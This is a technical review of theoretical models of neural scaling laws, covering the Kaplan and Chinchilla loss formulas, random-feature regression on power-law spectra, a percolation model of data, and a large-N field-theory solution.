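# Field-theory and statistical-mechanics models of neural scaling laws: what solvable toy models capture and what they miss

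## What neural scaling laws are and what a theory of them would have to predict

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that relates a trained neural network's error to the resources used to train it. The error falls as a power of the resource, usually towards a floor that more of the resource cannot lower. Each doubling of the training data, for example, removes the same fraction of the error above that floor. With the floor subtracted, a plot of error against the resource is a straight line on logarithmic axes. For language models, the line stays straight over a long range, in some cases more than a factor of a million. There is still no generally accepted explanation of why these laws hold or what determines the steepness of the line.

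Four quantities appear in nearly every version of the scaling laws. The test loss L measures the network's error on data it was not trained on. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the amount of training data, in tokens for text. C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to compute the correction, so C ≈ 6ND.

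Loss is still used to measure frontier models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which is e^L, as a shared yardstick for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has reservations about basing limits on it but notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, on raw text. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's published figures show that its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. These figures track loss over time, so the acceleration does not refute any scaling law. More compute, better data or better methods could each have caused it.

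### Two formulas for the loss

The modern literature starts with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When model size alone held performance back, the loss followed (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. When data alone held it back, the loss followed (D_c/D)^0.095. Against optimally spent compute the exponent was 0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. A single formula covered both resources at once:

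L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^(α_D)

Kaplan and colleagues chose this form to meet three requirements. Changing the vocabulary should only rescale the loss, the formula should reduce to the separate laws when N or D becomes infinite, and at large D it should expand in integer powers of 1/D. They acknowledged that the theoretical support for the third requirement was weaker. The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. If D stays fixed while N grows, the second term in the bracket eventually dominates and the loss levels off. Any theory has to reproduce such plateaus as well as the exponents.

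Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the uncertainty about the next token that even a perfect predictor would keep. The second term is the price of a finite model, and the third is the price of finite training on a finite sample. (A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that these constants fit the reconstructed data poorly, so the second digits deserve some suspicion.)

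Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to decide how to spend a budget. Fix C, replace D with C/(6N), and look for the N at which the loss is lowest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α_N · A/N^(α_N) = α_D · B/D^(α_D),

and from this the best model size grows as C^a with a = α_D/(α_N + α_D), about 0.46, while the best amount of data grows as C^0.54. Two other methods of estimation gave almost exactly one half for each. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73 for model size, which led them to advise 5.5 times more parameters and only 1.8 times more tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had kept the same for all training lengths, so that short runs looked worse than they needed to, and partly to the small size of most of the earlier models. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal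 Scaling* (2025) sets out, the best ratio D/N varies as C^((α_N − α_D)/(α_N + α_D)), so it hardly moves when the two exponents are close.

The test compared Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Both used about the same compute. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and Gopher a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Most of each predicted loss is the irreducible floor of 1.69.

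Halving the reducible part of the loss that comes from limited data requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/α_D), where α_D is the data-scaling exponent. That factor is 2 for an exponent of 1, about 10 for 0.3, and 1,024 for 0.1. Small errors in the exponent matter a good deal when it is small. If a theory predicts 0.12 and the true exponent is 0.1, the predicted factor is only about 320, roughly a third of what is needed.

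Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 and Hoffmann's of 0.34 are not directly comparable. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes how the whole loss falls, while Hoffmann's describes how the loss above E falls. With unlimited data, the local slope of the whole loss on Hoffmann's curve is about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, on either side of Kaplan's value. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from how each formula treats the floor, though the agreement is only rough because the two teams used different data and counted parameters differently.

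### Regression, spectra and kernels

Most of the solvable theories start from linear regression, because one can write its answer down exactly. School regression fits a line y = wx to some points. The general version first turns each input x into a list of N numbers, its features φ_1(x), …, φ_N(x), and predicts a weighted sum:

f(x) = w_1 φ_1(x) + … + w_N φ_N(x)

The features can be complicated functions of the input, but f is linear in the weights. The squared error over the D training examples is therefore quadratic in the weights, and minimizing it means solving N linear equations. If the features come from a network layer with random, frozen weights, this is a random feature model, and training adjusts only the weights in the final sum.

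When N exceeds D, many sets of weights fit the training examples perfectly, and some of them are wild. The usual remedy is the ridge penalty, an extra cost of γ(w_1² + … + w_N²). With a single feature the solution is

w = Σ φ(x_a) y_a / ( Σ φ(x_a)² + γ ),

where the sums run over the training examples. The penalty pulls w towards zero. It pulls hard when the feature varies little, and the pull fades as data accumulate. "Ridgeless" regression is the limit in which γ tends to 0.

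How fast a regression learns depends on how its features vary together. With two features, the data form a cloud in a plane, often a stretched ellipse, with a large variance λ_1 along the long axis and a smaller variance λ_2 along the short axis. With N features there are N such axes, called the principal directions. Their variances, listed from largest to smallest, form the spectrum of the covariance matrix, the table of average products of pairs of features. In many natural datasets the spectrum is close to a power law, λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α). If the spectrum exponent α is 0.3, the tenth direction has about a twentieth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a four-hundredth. The target, the function that the regression tries to learn, has a component of size y_k along direction k, and y_k² ∝ k^−(1+β) defines the target exponent β.

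The same regression has a second form. Define the kernel K(x, x′) = φ_1(x)φ_1(x′) + … + φ_N(x)φ_N(x′), which is large when two inputs look alike to the features. The prediction then becomes a weighted sum over the training examples,

f(x) = c_1 K(x, x_1) + … + c_D K(x, x_D),

with D unknowns in place of N. The number of features can now be infinite, since only the kernel enters. Its spectrum is the same as that of the covariance matrix, so everything about power laws carries over.

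A neural network is not linear in its parameters, and this is where width comes in. Near its starting parameters θ_0, any network obeys the approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + Σ_i (θ_i − θ_0,i) · ∂f/∂θ_i,

with the derivatives taken at θ_0. That is linear regression on fixed features, namely the slopes of the output with respect to each parameter. The approximation is good as long as the parameters stay close to home. In a very wide network with a conventional starting scale they do: as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain, each weight changes negligibly, yet the many small changes add up to a substantial change in the output. Training such a network on squared error by small steps amounts to regression with a kernel that theorists call the neural tangent kernel.

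Dividing the final layer by the width, instead of by its square root, makes the weights move further, so the internal features change even in an infinitely wide network. Simon and colleagues consider the lack of such feature learning the main defect of the kernel description, which often overestimates how much data a real network needs.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguished two reasons why a loss can fall as a power law. The two are easy to confuse on a graph, but one is much more informative than the other.

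When a model has a fixed size and plentiful data, its loss is close to the best it can reach, and the remaining gap comes from sampling noise. An average over D examples has a variance proportional to 1/D, so if the loss depends smoothly on such averages, the gap also shrinks as 1/D. The same argument applies to a network whose width grows while its data stay fixed. Bahri and colleagues call this variance-limited scaling. The prediction is clear but uninformative about the data, because the exponent is 1 for every dataset.

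Resolution-limited scaling occurs when the scarce resource is the one being increased. The exponent then usually lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data.

| | More data D | Larger model N |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited | Data plentiful for the model: gap to the limit falls as 1/D | Model large for the data: gap falls as 1/width (1/N in linear models) |
| Resolution-limited | Data scarce: loss falls as D^(−α_D) | Model small: loss falls as N^(−α_N) |

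Bahri and colleagues gave two derivations of the data-dependent exponents. The geometric one assumes that the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface. With D training points, the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving the distance takes 2^d times as much data. If the network fits the training points exactly and both it and the target are smooth, the loss falls as a power of that distance, typically at least the fourth for a piecewise linear network. The exponent is then about 4/d, which is 1 for a four-dimensional surface and 0.1 for a forty-dimensional one. Small networks trained to imitate another random network followed this relation. The relation was much less clear for standard image datasets.

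The other derivation uses the spectrum. Let a linear "teacher" with a huge number of features and random weights of equal typical size generate the targets, and let the "student" regression have room for only N directions. At best it captures the N largest, and it misses

λ_(N+1) + λ_(N+2) + … ≈ ∫ k^−(1+α) dk from N to ∞ = N^(−α)/α.

So the loss falls with exponent α. With unlimited features and D examples, the sum is much the same because D examples can determine about D directions, so α_N = α_D = α. In this teacher, each direction contributes in proportion to its variance, so β equals α. Bahri and colleagues found this pattern in random feature models on images of handwritten digits and connected it with the geometric argument that a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface has a spectrum with α proportional to 1/d.

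This distinction separates the two formulas for language models. At fixed N and very large D, Kaplan's formula approaches its limit as 1/D, because it assumes variance-limited behaviour. Hoffmann's approaches its limit as D^(−0.28) at every model size. The two formulas cannot both have the right form for the same experiment, but part of the gap may come from differences between the experiments. Kaplan's team reused a limited dataset and stopped training when the test loss stopped falling, while Hoffmann's runs mostly saw each token once.

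### What physicists bring: solvable models, disorder and renormalisation

A solvable model is an idealised system that is simple enough to calculate exactly and is studied because it behaves like a more complicated one. The hydrogen atom plays this role in atomic physics. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) compare their aim with that of statistical mechanics, which derives the laws of heat from the motion of molecules. They aim to derive the loss curve from a microscopic description of the data and the learner.

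The training examples are drawn at random, and so are the frozen weights of a random feature model. Physicists call such ingredients disorder, by analogy with impurities that sit at random but fixed places in a crystal. Theorists calculate the loss averaged over all draws, and in a large system almost every draw gives a loss close to that average. The average is hard to calculate because the solution of a regression contains the inverse of a random matrix, and the average of an inverse is not the inverse of the average. If a number is 1 or 3 with equal chance, its mean is 2, but the mean of its inverse is 2/3, not 1/2. Random matrix theory provides ways to calculate such averages. The calculation becomes manageable when N and D go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, a limit in which both still affect the loss.

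The renormalisation group (RG) is a procedure for finding which details of a large system matter on large scales. One example is a grid of spins, arrows that point up or down, in which couplings between neighbours tend to align them and heat tends to disrupt the alignment. The first step, coarse-graining, divides the grid into three-by-three blocks and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of its spins do, which discards the fine detail. The second step, rescaling, shrinks the grid threefold so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were. One then works out what couplings between the new spins would produce the remaining patterns. The result is a system of the same general kind with altered couplings, so one can repeat the procedure. Each round makes the spins look more independent if the grid is hot and more uniform if it is cold. At one temperature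 in between, the couplings approach a fixed point, a set of values that further rounds do not change.

At a fixed point the system looks the same at every magnification, so its quantities have no preferred scale and can only vary as power laws. To find the exponents, one starts slightly away from the fixed point and follows the deviation. Perturbations that grow from round to round, such as a change in temperature, are called relevant, and those that die away, such as the choice between a square and a triangular grid, are called irrelevant. Universality means that systems that differ only in irrelevant ways flow to the same fixed point and share their exponents, even when one is a magnet and the other a boiling fluid.

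Power laws have many origins, so reading neural scaling laws in the same way requires evidence, and the evidence so far is mixed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes fitted exponents as depending more on the data than on the architecture, a regularity that current theory explains only in part. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents need not be universal. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents and the data mostly change the coefficients, such as A and B, which is nearly the reverse of the usual view.

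### Four grades of success

Many mechanisms produce power laws, so a theory's agreement with a scaling curve can be weak or strong evidence for it. We should distinguish four grades of success.

1. The theory reproduces the shape of the curves: power laws, plateaus and the joint dependence on N and D.
2. It relates exponents to one another, so that measuring one fixes another.
3. It predicts an exponent from something measured independently of the loss curves.
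4. It predicts a result that nobody has yet measured.

Grade 1 is easy to reach, since both formulas for language models do so with fitted constants and no mechanism. A good fit also does not ensure a good forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts poorly when fitted to the low-compute runs and extrapolated across a fiftyfold gap in compute.

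Relations between exponents are harder to predict correctly by accident. The linear model of Bahri and colleagues predicts α_N = α_D, a grade 2 result that can be compared with Hoffmann's values of 0.34 and 0.28, which are close but not equal. Whether this difference counts as a failure depends on the error bars and on whether the linear model was meant to apply to a transformer.

Most of the current debate is about grade 3. The independent measurement might be the spectrum of a dataset, the dimension of its surface or some statistic of its text. It must not involve the loss curve, because a theory with one adjustable number can always match one exponent. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) report a formula of this kind for α_D. It has no free parameters and matches networks they trained on two text collections.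 Simon and colleagues regard it as progress but hold that no framework can yet predict exponents in advance across realistic settings.

Grade 4 does not strictly require the other three. Chinchilla was a successful prediction from curve fitting alone, though a modest one, because the predicted optimum was not far beyond the range of the data. A theory with a mechanism should be able to make riskier predictions, such as where a power law breaks down. Maloney and colleagues derive such a breakdown for models or datasets whose size exceeds the number of directions underlying the data. When they wrote, no experiment on large language models had shown it.

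## The Maloney–Roberts–Sully model: random features trained on power-law data

Maloney and colleagues designed their model around the spectra of two real datasets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each described by 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and for each token they used the 768 numbers by which the language model GPT-2 represents it. In both datasets the variances of the principal directions followed an approximate power law from about the tenth direction onwards, then dropped steeply to zero near the end of the list. Using more examples moved the drop further out, and so did using more of the pixels or more of GPT-2's numbers. (GPT-2 learned its numbers in training, so the WikiText spectrum partly reflects a trained network and not only the text.)

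These two spectra have no gap between a few directions with large variances and the rest. Statisticians usually look for such a gap when they simplify a dataset, keeping the directions above it and discarding the others as noise. Here, every further direction explains a little more of the data, and a learner that can use more directions keeps improving.

### A linear map in place of a network

If a network turns 3,072 pixel values into 10,000 features and each feature is just a weighted sum of pixels, only 3,072 of the features can be independent, and the other 6,928 principal directions have zero variance. Maloney and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. They then passed each weighted sum through a ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the power law in the variances continued beyond the 3,072nd direction. Its length then depended on the smaller of the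 number of features and the number of examples.

Exact averages over a nonlinear map are hard to calculate, so the model uses a linear one. Because a linear map cannot create new directions, the model starts with a very large number M of latent directions, which represent all the useful nonlinear combinations of pixels that a network could compute. The learner has fewer than M features, each a random weighted sum of these latent quantities. In simulations with M = 5,000, the resulting spectra behaved like those of the ReLU features on CIFAR-10, with a power law whose length followed the smaller of N and D.

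The model has four parts:

1. Each input x consists of M independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. The k-th has variance λ_k = λ_1 k^−(1+α).
2. A linear teacher supplies the target, y = w_1x_1 + … + w_Mx_M. As in the teacher of Bahri and colleagues, its weights are random and of equal typical size, so β = α.
3. The learner has N features, φ_j = u_j1x_1 + … + u_jMx_M, whose random weights stay frozen.
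4. The learner predicts θ_1φ_1 + … + θ_Nφ_N, and ridge regression on D examples determines the weights θ.

The model produces the usual scaling laws only when M is much larger than N and D. The teacher uses all M directions so that there is always more detail to learn, which the paper takes to represent predicting text. N counts features, whereas scaling laws for real networks count parameters. The wide-network approximation has one feature per parameter, which partly justifies treating the two alike. The regression is solved exactly, as if training had run forever, so the model does not describe how performance scales with compute.

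### The loss without a ridge penalty

In the ridgeless limit, and without noise in the targets, the average test loss is

L = (σ²/2) · Δ_N/(1 − N/D) when N < D,

L = (σ²/2) · Δ_D/(1 − D/N) when N > D,

where σ² is the variance of a single teacher weight. The quantity Δ_n is the positive solution of

tr[Λ/(Δ_n + nΛ)] = 1, or equally Σ_k λ_k/(Δ_n + nλ_k) = 1.

Here Λ is the table with the variances λ_k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and "tr" means the sum of the diagonal entries.

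This equation is easier to understand after multiplying both sides by n:

Σ_k nλ_k/(Δ_n + nλ_k) = n.

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and is the average share of direction k that n random features capture. The shares add up to n because n independent features span n dimensions. The features capture almost all of a direction whose variance is far above Δ_n/n, and almost none of one whose variance is far below it. The missed share of direction k is Δ_n/(Δ_n + nλ_k). Multiplying this share by λ_k and summing over all directions gives Δ_n, so Δ_n is the variance that n random features miss.

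With unlimited data, the loss is therefore proportional to Δ_N. When D is finite but larger than N, the part of the target that the features don't capture acts as noise, because for Gaussian data it is statistically independent of the features. Fitting N weights to D noisy examples multiplies the error by 1/(1 − N/D), a standard least-squares result for large N and D, and this gives the first formula. The second formula has the same form with N and D exchanged. The field-theory treatment in the next section explains this symmetry.

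### From the spectrum to the exponent

Set λ_1 = 1 and insert the power law into the equation for Δ_n:

Σ_k 1/(n + Δ_n k^(1+α)) = 1.

When n is large and M much larger still, many terms contribute and neighbouring ones are nearly equal, so an integral over k from 0 to infinity can replace the sum. Substituting k = (n/Δ_n)^(1/(1+α)) · s moves all the dependence on n outside the integral:

(1/n) · (n/Δ_n)^(1/(1+α)) · I = 1, with I = ∫ ds/(1 + s^(1+α)) from 0 to ∞.

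The integral is a plain number, I = (π/(1+α))/sin(π/(1+α)). Solving for Δ_n gives

Δ_n = I^(1+α) · n^(−α).

The missed variance and the loss both fall as power laws with exponent α, whether features or examples are the limiting factor, so α_N = α_D = α.

For α = 1 the integral is π/2 and Δ_n is about 2.47/n. A learner with 100 random features misses a variance of 0.0247, and one with 1,000 misses 0.00247. The 100 features capture about 98% of the tenth direction, half of the 64th, 29% of the hundredth and 0.4% of the thousandth, so some of their capacity goes to directions with very little variance.

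At α = 1, the best possible N features, the top N principal directions, would leave a loss of about 1/N. Random features give a loss 2.47 times as large, with the same exponent. At α = 0.3 their loss is only 1.6 times the minimum, but closing the gap takes nearly five times as many features because the loss falls so slowly with N.

Here is the loss at α = 1 for a fixed sample of D = 1,000, leaving out the prefactor σ²/2:

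| Features N | 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.027 | 0.0099 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.0049 | 0.0027 |

The loss falls, climbs to infinity at N = D, and then falls again towards a plateau of 0.00247 set by the data. This shape is called double descent. At N = D the learner has just enough weights to fit every example exactly, which it does by fitting the missed directions as if they were signal. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

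Maloney and colleagues tested their solution by drawing data from the model, solving the regressions numerically and measuring the error on fresh examples. With M = 6,000, the results lay on the predicted curves for several values of α, except when N or D was below about 10, where the large-size approximation fails. This agreement is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it is not evidence about real networks, because the simulated data came from the same assumptions as the theory.

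### What the scaling law depends on

Suppose all M directions had variance 1. The equation for Δ_n becomes M/(Δ_n + n) = 1, so Δ_n = M − n. A learner with a tenth as many features as there are directions would still miss 90% of the variance. The loss would fall linearly to zero, so on logarithmic axes it would stay almost flat and then drop steeply. A scaling law in this model therefore requires structure in the data, which a large random problem lacks. Maloney and colleagues found the same linear decline in a simpler regression on structureless inputs.

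Maloney, Roberts and Sully also tried power-law data without a separate latent space, so the learner's N features were the inputs themselves. The loss fell as D^(−α) but had no plateau at large D. Adding features also added terms to the teacher, so the task became harder as the model grew. The final model therefore uses a latent space whose dimension M is separate from N.

The plateaus also determine how N and D should grow. If N grows alone, the loss gets stuck at Δ_D, and if D grows alone, it gets stuck at Δ_N. If both grow in a fixed ratio, the loss keeps falling as D^(−α), though without a ridge penalty the ratio must not be 1. With the best ridge penalty, the simulations closely followed

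L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α.

Starting from N = D with α = 1, doubling N alone cuts this loss by a quarter, while doubling both N and D cuts it by half. If training compute is proportional to N × D, setting N = D reaches a given loss with the least compute. Roughly, each new example lets the learner determine one more direction, which takes one more feature to represent.

Hoffmann and colleagues recommend growing models and datasets in proportion, which agrees with this result. The agreement is weak evidence for the mechanism, because their fitted formula gives the same advice whenever α_N = α_D. The model's sharper prediction is that the two exponents are equal and both match the spectrum. The section on empirical tests covers whether real networks bear this out.

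### When a resource exceeds the latent dimension

These results assume that M is larger than both N and D. If N exceeds M, the features determine x completely, and the only unknowns are the teacher's M weights. M noiseless examples are then enough to solve for them. In simulations with M = 1,000 and N above 1,000, the loss followed the power law as D grew, then dropped abruptly to zero at D = 1,000. The same drop occurs when D exceeds M and N reaches M.

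Random noise in the targets makes this ending less abrupt. Once both N and D exceed M, only the noise is left to average away, and the loss falls as 1/D whatever the spectrum. This is slower than before if α is above 1, but faster if α is below 1, as it is for language models. In that case, further data would become more useful once the latent directions are exhausted.

Maloney and colleagues suggested looking for M in language models by fitting a corrected formula,

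L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α − 1/M^α.

The new term is hard to detect because it is a constant, and fitting a formula with a free floor, such as Hoffmann's, would absorb it into the irreducible loss E, making the floor look lower. To detect it, one would need to know E independently, or have models with N close enough to M that the formula itself breaks down. The effect can be large when the exponent is small. For α = 0.1 and unlimited data, the subtracted term is already half as large as the main one when N is a thousandth of M.

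A huge M also need not contradict the geometric theory of Bahri and colleagues, in which natural data lie on a low-dimensional surface. To compare the two, Maloney and colleagues measured how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the sample grows. In their simulated data it fell as about D^(−α/12), which corresponds to a dimension of 12/α. For α = 1, the data behaved like a 12-dimensional set even though they had thousands of independent directions, and changing M made no visible difference. Most of those directions have too little variance to affect distances much, but they are enough to keep the loss falling.

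### Where the assumed spectrum comes from

The model takes α as given and converts a power law in the data into a power law in the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes this kind of explanation as a popular suggestion, and cites Zipf's law for word frequencies and the spectra of natural images as examples of such power laws in data.

The evidence for power laws in images is decades older than neural scaling laws. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes Daniel Ruderman's measurements of how contrast in natural scenes is divided between coarse and fine patterns. The power at spatial frequency f fell as f^−(2−η), with η = 0.19. When Ruderman reduced every image to pure black and white, η changed only to 0.20. Such a power law means that the images have similar statistics at every magnification, as does a system at a renormalisation-group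 fixed point.

This implies a power-law spectrum. In a two-dimensional image, the number of wave patterns with frequency below f grows as f², so the variance of the k-th pattern falls as k^−(1−η/2), or about k^−0.9. This is slightly too slow for the model, which requires a power above 1. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, report powers of 1.29 and 1.35 for CIFAR-10, depending on the range they fit. The two sets of images are quite different, so the numbers need not agree. Still, scale invariance seems to explain why images have a power law better than it explains which exponent they have.

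### What nonlinear features do to the spectrum

If the exponent of the raw data is to determine the exponent of the loss, it has to survive the network's nonlinear features. The main theorem of Paquette and colleagues shows when it does. They consider Gaussian inputs with variances proportional to j^−(1+α), a random first layer, and an activation function that is a polynomial of degree p. For nearly all of the features' principal directions, the j-th variance is of the order of

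( (log(j+1))^(p−1) / j )^(1+α).

The exponent is the same as the input's, apart from a logarithmic correction. For example, when p = 2, squaring a weighted sum of inputs produces products x_a x_b, each with variance of about λ_aλ_b ∝ (ab)^−(1+α). Roughly X log X pairs have ab no larger than X, so the product with the j-th largest variance has ab of about j/log j, which gives the formula.

The argument also explains how ReLU features could lengthen the power law on CIFAR-10. There are about v²/2 distinct pairwise products of v inputs, so the power law can continue over far more than v directions. The theorem permits almost v^p features. It does not cover ReLU, but numerical experiments with ReLU, and with real CIFAR-10 images in place of Gaussian data, gave similar decays.

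But the logarithms seriously complicate predictions of loss exponents. Paquette and colleagues started from a spectrum with power 1.31, fitted the features' spectrum between directions 11 and 200, and found powers of only 1.06 to 1.17 for quadratic and cubic activations. Because α is the power minus 1, it fell from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. If the loss followed the fitted values, halving it would require between about 60 and 100,000 times as much data, compared with about nine times for the original exponent. The theorem guarantees the inherited exponent only for a very long spectrum.

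Training changes the spectrum too. On CIFAR-10, random networks mostly had flatter spectra than the images. After training, the last layer's spectrum was steeper than the images', with an exponent of 1.40 to 1.53 compared with 1.35 over the same range. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) also cites recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Variances there fall roughly as 1/k even when experimenters remove the power law from the images, so the input cannot fully explain the power law in the cortex.

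A longer spectrum is also not enough to keep the loss falling, as Maloney and colleagues found when they applied a ReLU layer to their synthetic data. They reduced the latent directions to 784 inputs and computed 20,000 random ReLU features from them. The spectrum extended well past 784 directions, but the loss stopped improving once D passed 784. When they trained the same kind of learner to tell sevens from nines in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the loss kept falling.

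Their explanation is that the reduction to 784 inputs had destroyed information that the teacher used. The ReLU created new directions, but these were unrelated to the lost ones. In the digit images, the pixels still contain nearly all the information needed to identify the digit, and nonlinear features can extract it. This is a gap in the model. Its linear map from a large latent space imitates the spectrum of a nonlinear network, but the modeller sets how useful the extra directions are by choosing the teacher. For a real task, this usefulness, which the target exponent β describes, has to be measured.

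### A percolation model of the data

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, objects that earlier models assume power-law structure without explaining why it appears in such different kinds of data. Brill proposes an explanation from percolation theory, the study of clusters that form when one fills the sites of a grid at random. If few sites are full, the clusters are small and separate. Above a critical fraction of full sites, one cluster extends across the grid. At that fraction, clusters of all sizes occur, and their number falls with size as a power law.

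In Brill's model the grid is the space of possible inputs, and two neighbouring inputs belong together if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A cluster is then a subtask, such as writing sonnets or choosing chess moves. The grid has many dimensions, and at six or more the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) at the threshold. The share of filled sites that lie in clusters of size s or more is proportional to

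∫ s′ · s′^(−5/2) ds′ ∝ s^(−1/2).

Brill takes a cluster's rank k, with 1 for the largest, to be proportional to this share, so cluster size falls as s ∝ k^(−2). Each cluster contributes to the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the contributions fall as k^−(1+α) with α = 1. The exponent is now derived from the mathematics of random clusters rather than measured.

However, the step from share to rank is doubtful. The rank of a cluster is the number of clusters at least as large, and on the full grid that number falls as s^(−3/2). This gives s ∝ k^(−2/3), which falls too slowly to produce a positive α. Brill's k^(−2) is correct for clusters grown from randomly chosen sites, because this procedure favours large clusters. The paper's simulations generate their data this way, so they cannot settle whether natural data should have the same bias.

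If the k^(−2) law holds, the model's prediction differs from that of Maloney and colleagues. A learner with N adjustable degrees of freedom can use them to fit the largest clusters first, and if it is flexible enough, its loss falls as about 1/N. The loss falls more slowly with data, because a random example falls into the k-th cluster with probability proportional to k^(−2), so D examples reach only about the first √D clusters. The remaining clusters hold a share of the data proportional to 1/√D, and the loss falls as D^(−0.5). In general, if the probability is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then α_N = α and α_D = α/(1+α).

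The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much can be learned from a single example. In the latent-direction model, each example mixes all M directions, so D examples determine about D of them, whereas in Brill's model each example belongs to one subtask and carries no information about the others. Text is probably somewhere in between, since a page of Python helps little with sonnets but somewhat with other code.

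Brill tested the predicted laws with 316 simulated clusters at a time and a learner based on nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the closest training example. The median losses over 50 random datasets matched the theory well. But the learner received each point's cluster and the distances within that cluster as input, whereas a neural network would have to discover both.

Brill's predictions match language models only loosely. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.28, and a later replication estimated 0.37, both below Brill's 0.5. Brill takes the shortfall to mean that more efficient learning is possible, which makes the prediction an upper limit and rather hard to refute. For model size, the predicted exponent is 1 if every parameter is a degree of freedom, or 0.387 if the degrees of freedom grow only with network width, based on the widths of the Chinchilla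 models. The observed value is about 0.35, but choosing the conversion that comes closest to it would make the result a fit to the data instead of a prediction.

The model also needs the data to be near the percolation threshold. Brill gives no mechanism that would push them there, but argues that these are the datasets people collect and train on. Data far below the threshold are nearly random, so there is little to learn. Far above it, a single cluster depends on many dimensions at once, which makes learning too slow to be practical. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) has since used critical percolation to generate artificial data for studying neural networks. Brill lists the search for percolation clusters in natural data as future work.

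## Solving the same model with large-N field theory

The exact formulas of Maloney and colleagues hold only when the ridge penalty γ vanishes, which is the worst choice when N and D are close. For a well-tuned penalty, they fitted the formula L ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^α to simulations. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the same model for every value of γ. The solution confirms the fitted formula up to a correction factor, adds a scaling law for the best penalty, and explains why N and D play interchangeable roles.

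### From an average to an action

Put the D training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix x, and the random weights of the N features in the rows of a matrix u. The features then form the matrix φ = ux, with one row per feature and one column per example. Ridge regression on targets y has the solution

θ = yφᵀq = yQφᵀ, with q = (γ + φφᵀ)^(−1) and Q = (γ + φᵀφ)^(−1).

The matrix q has N rows and corresponds to regression with a weight per feature, while Q has D rows and corresponds to regression with a weight per example. Physicists call these matrix inverses resolvents.

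Averaging over the teacher's weights is easy and leaves

L = (σ²/2) · ⟨ |x̂ − xφᵀqφ̂|² ⟩,

where x̂ is a new input, φ̂ = ux̂ are its features, and the angle brackets mean an average over x, x̂ and u. All of these are Gaussian. A Gaussian number z with variance v has a probability density proportional to exp(−z²/2v), so the density of all the numbers together is proportional to e^(−S), with

S = ½ Σ x_ka²/λ_k + ½ Σ u_jk² + (the same term for x̂).

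This sets the variance of each random weight to 1; any other value would only change the units of γ. Field theorists call S an action and calculate the average of a quantity by integrating it against e^(−S). Here the action contains only squares, which is the simplest case, but the average is still hard to calculate because the quantity being averaged contains the inverse q.

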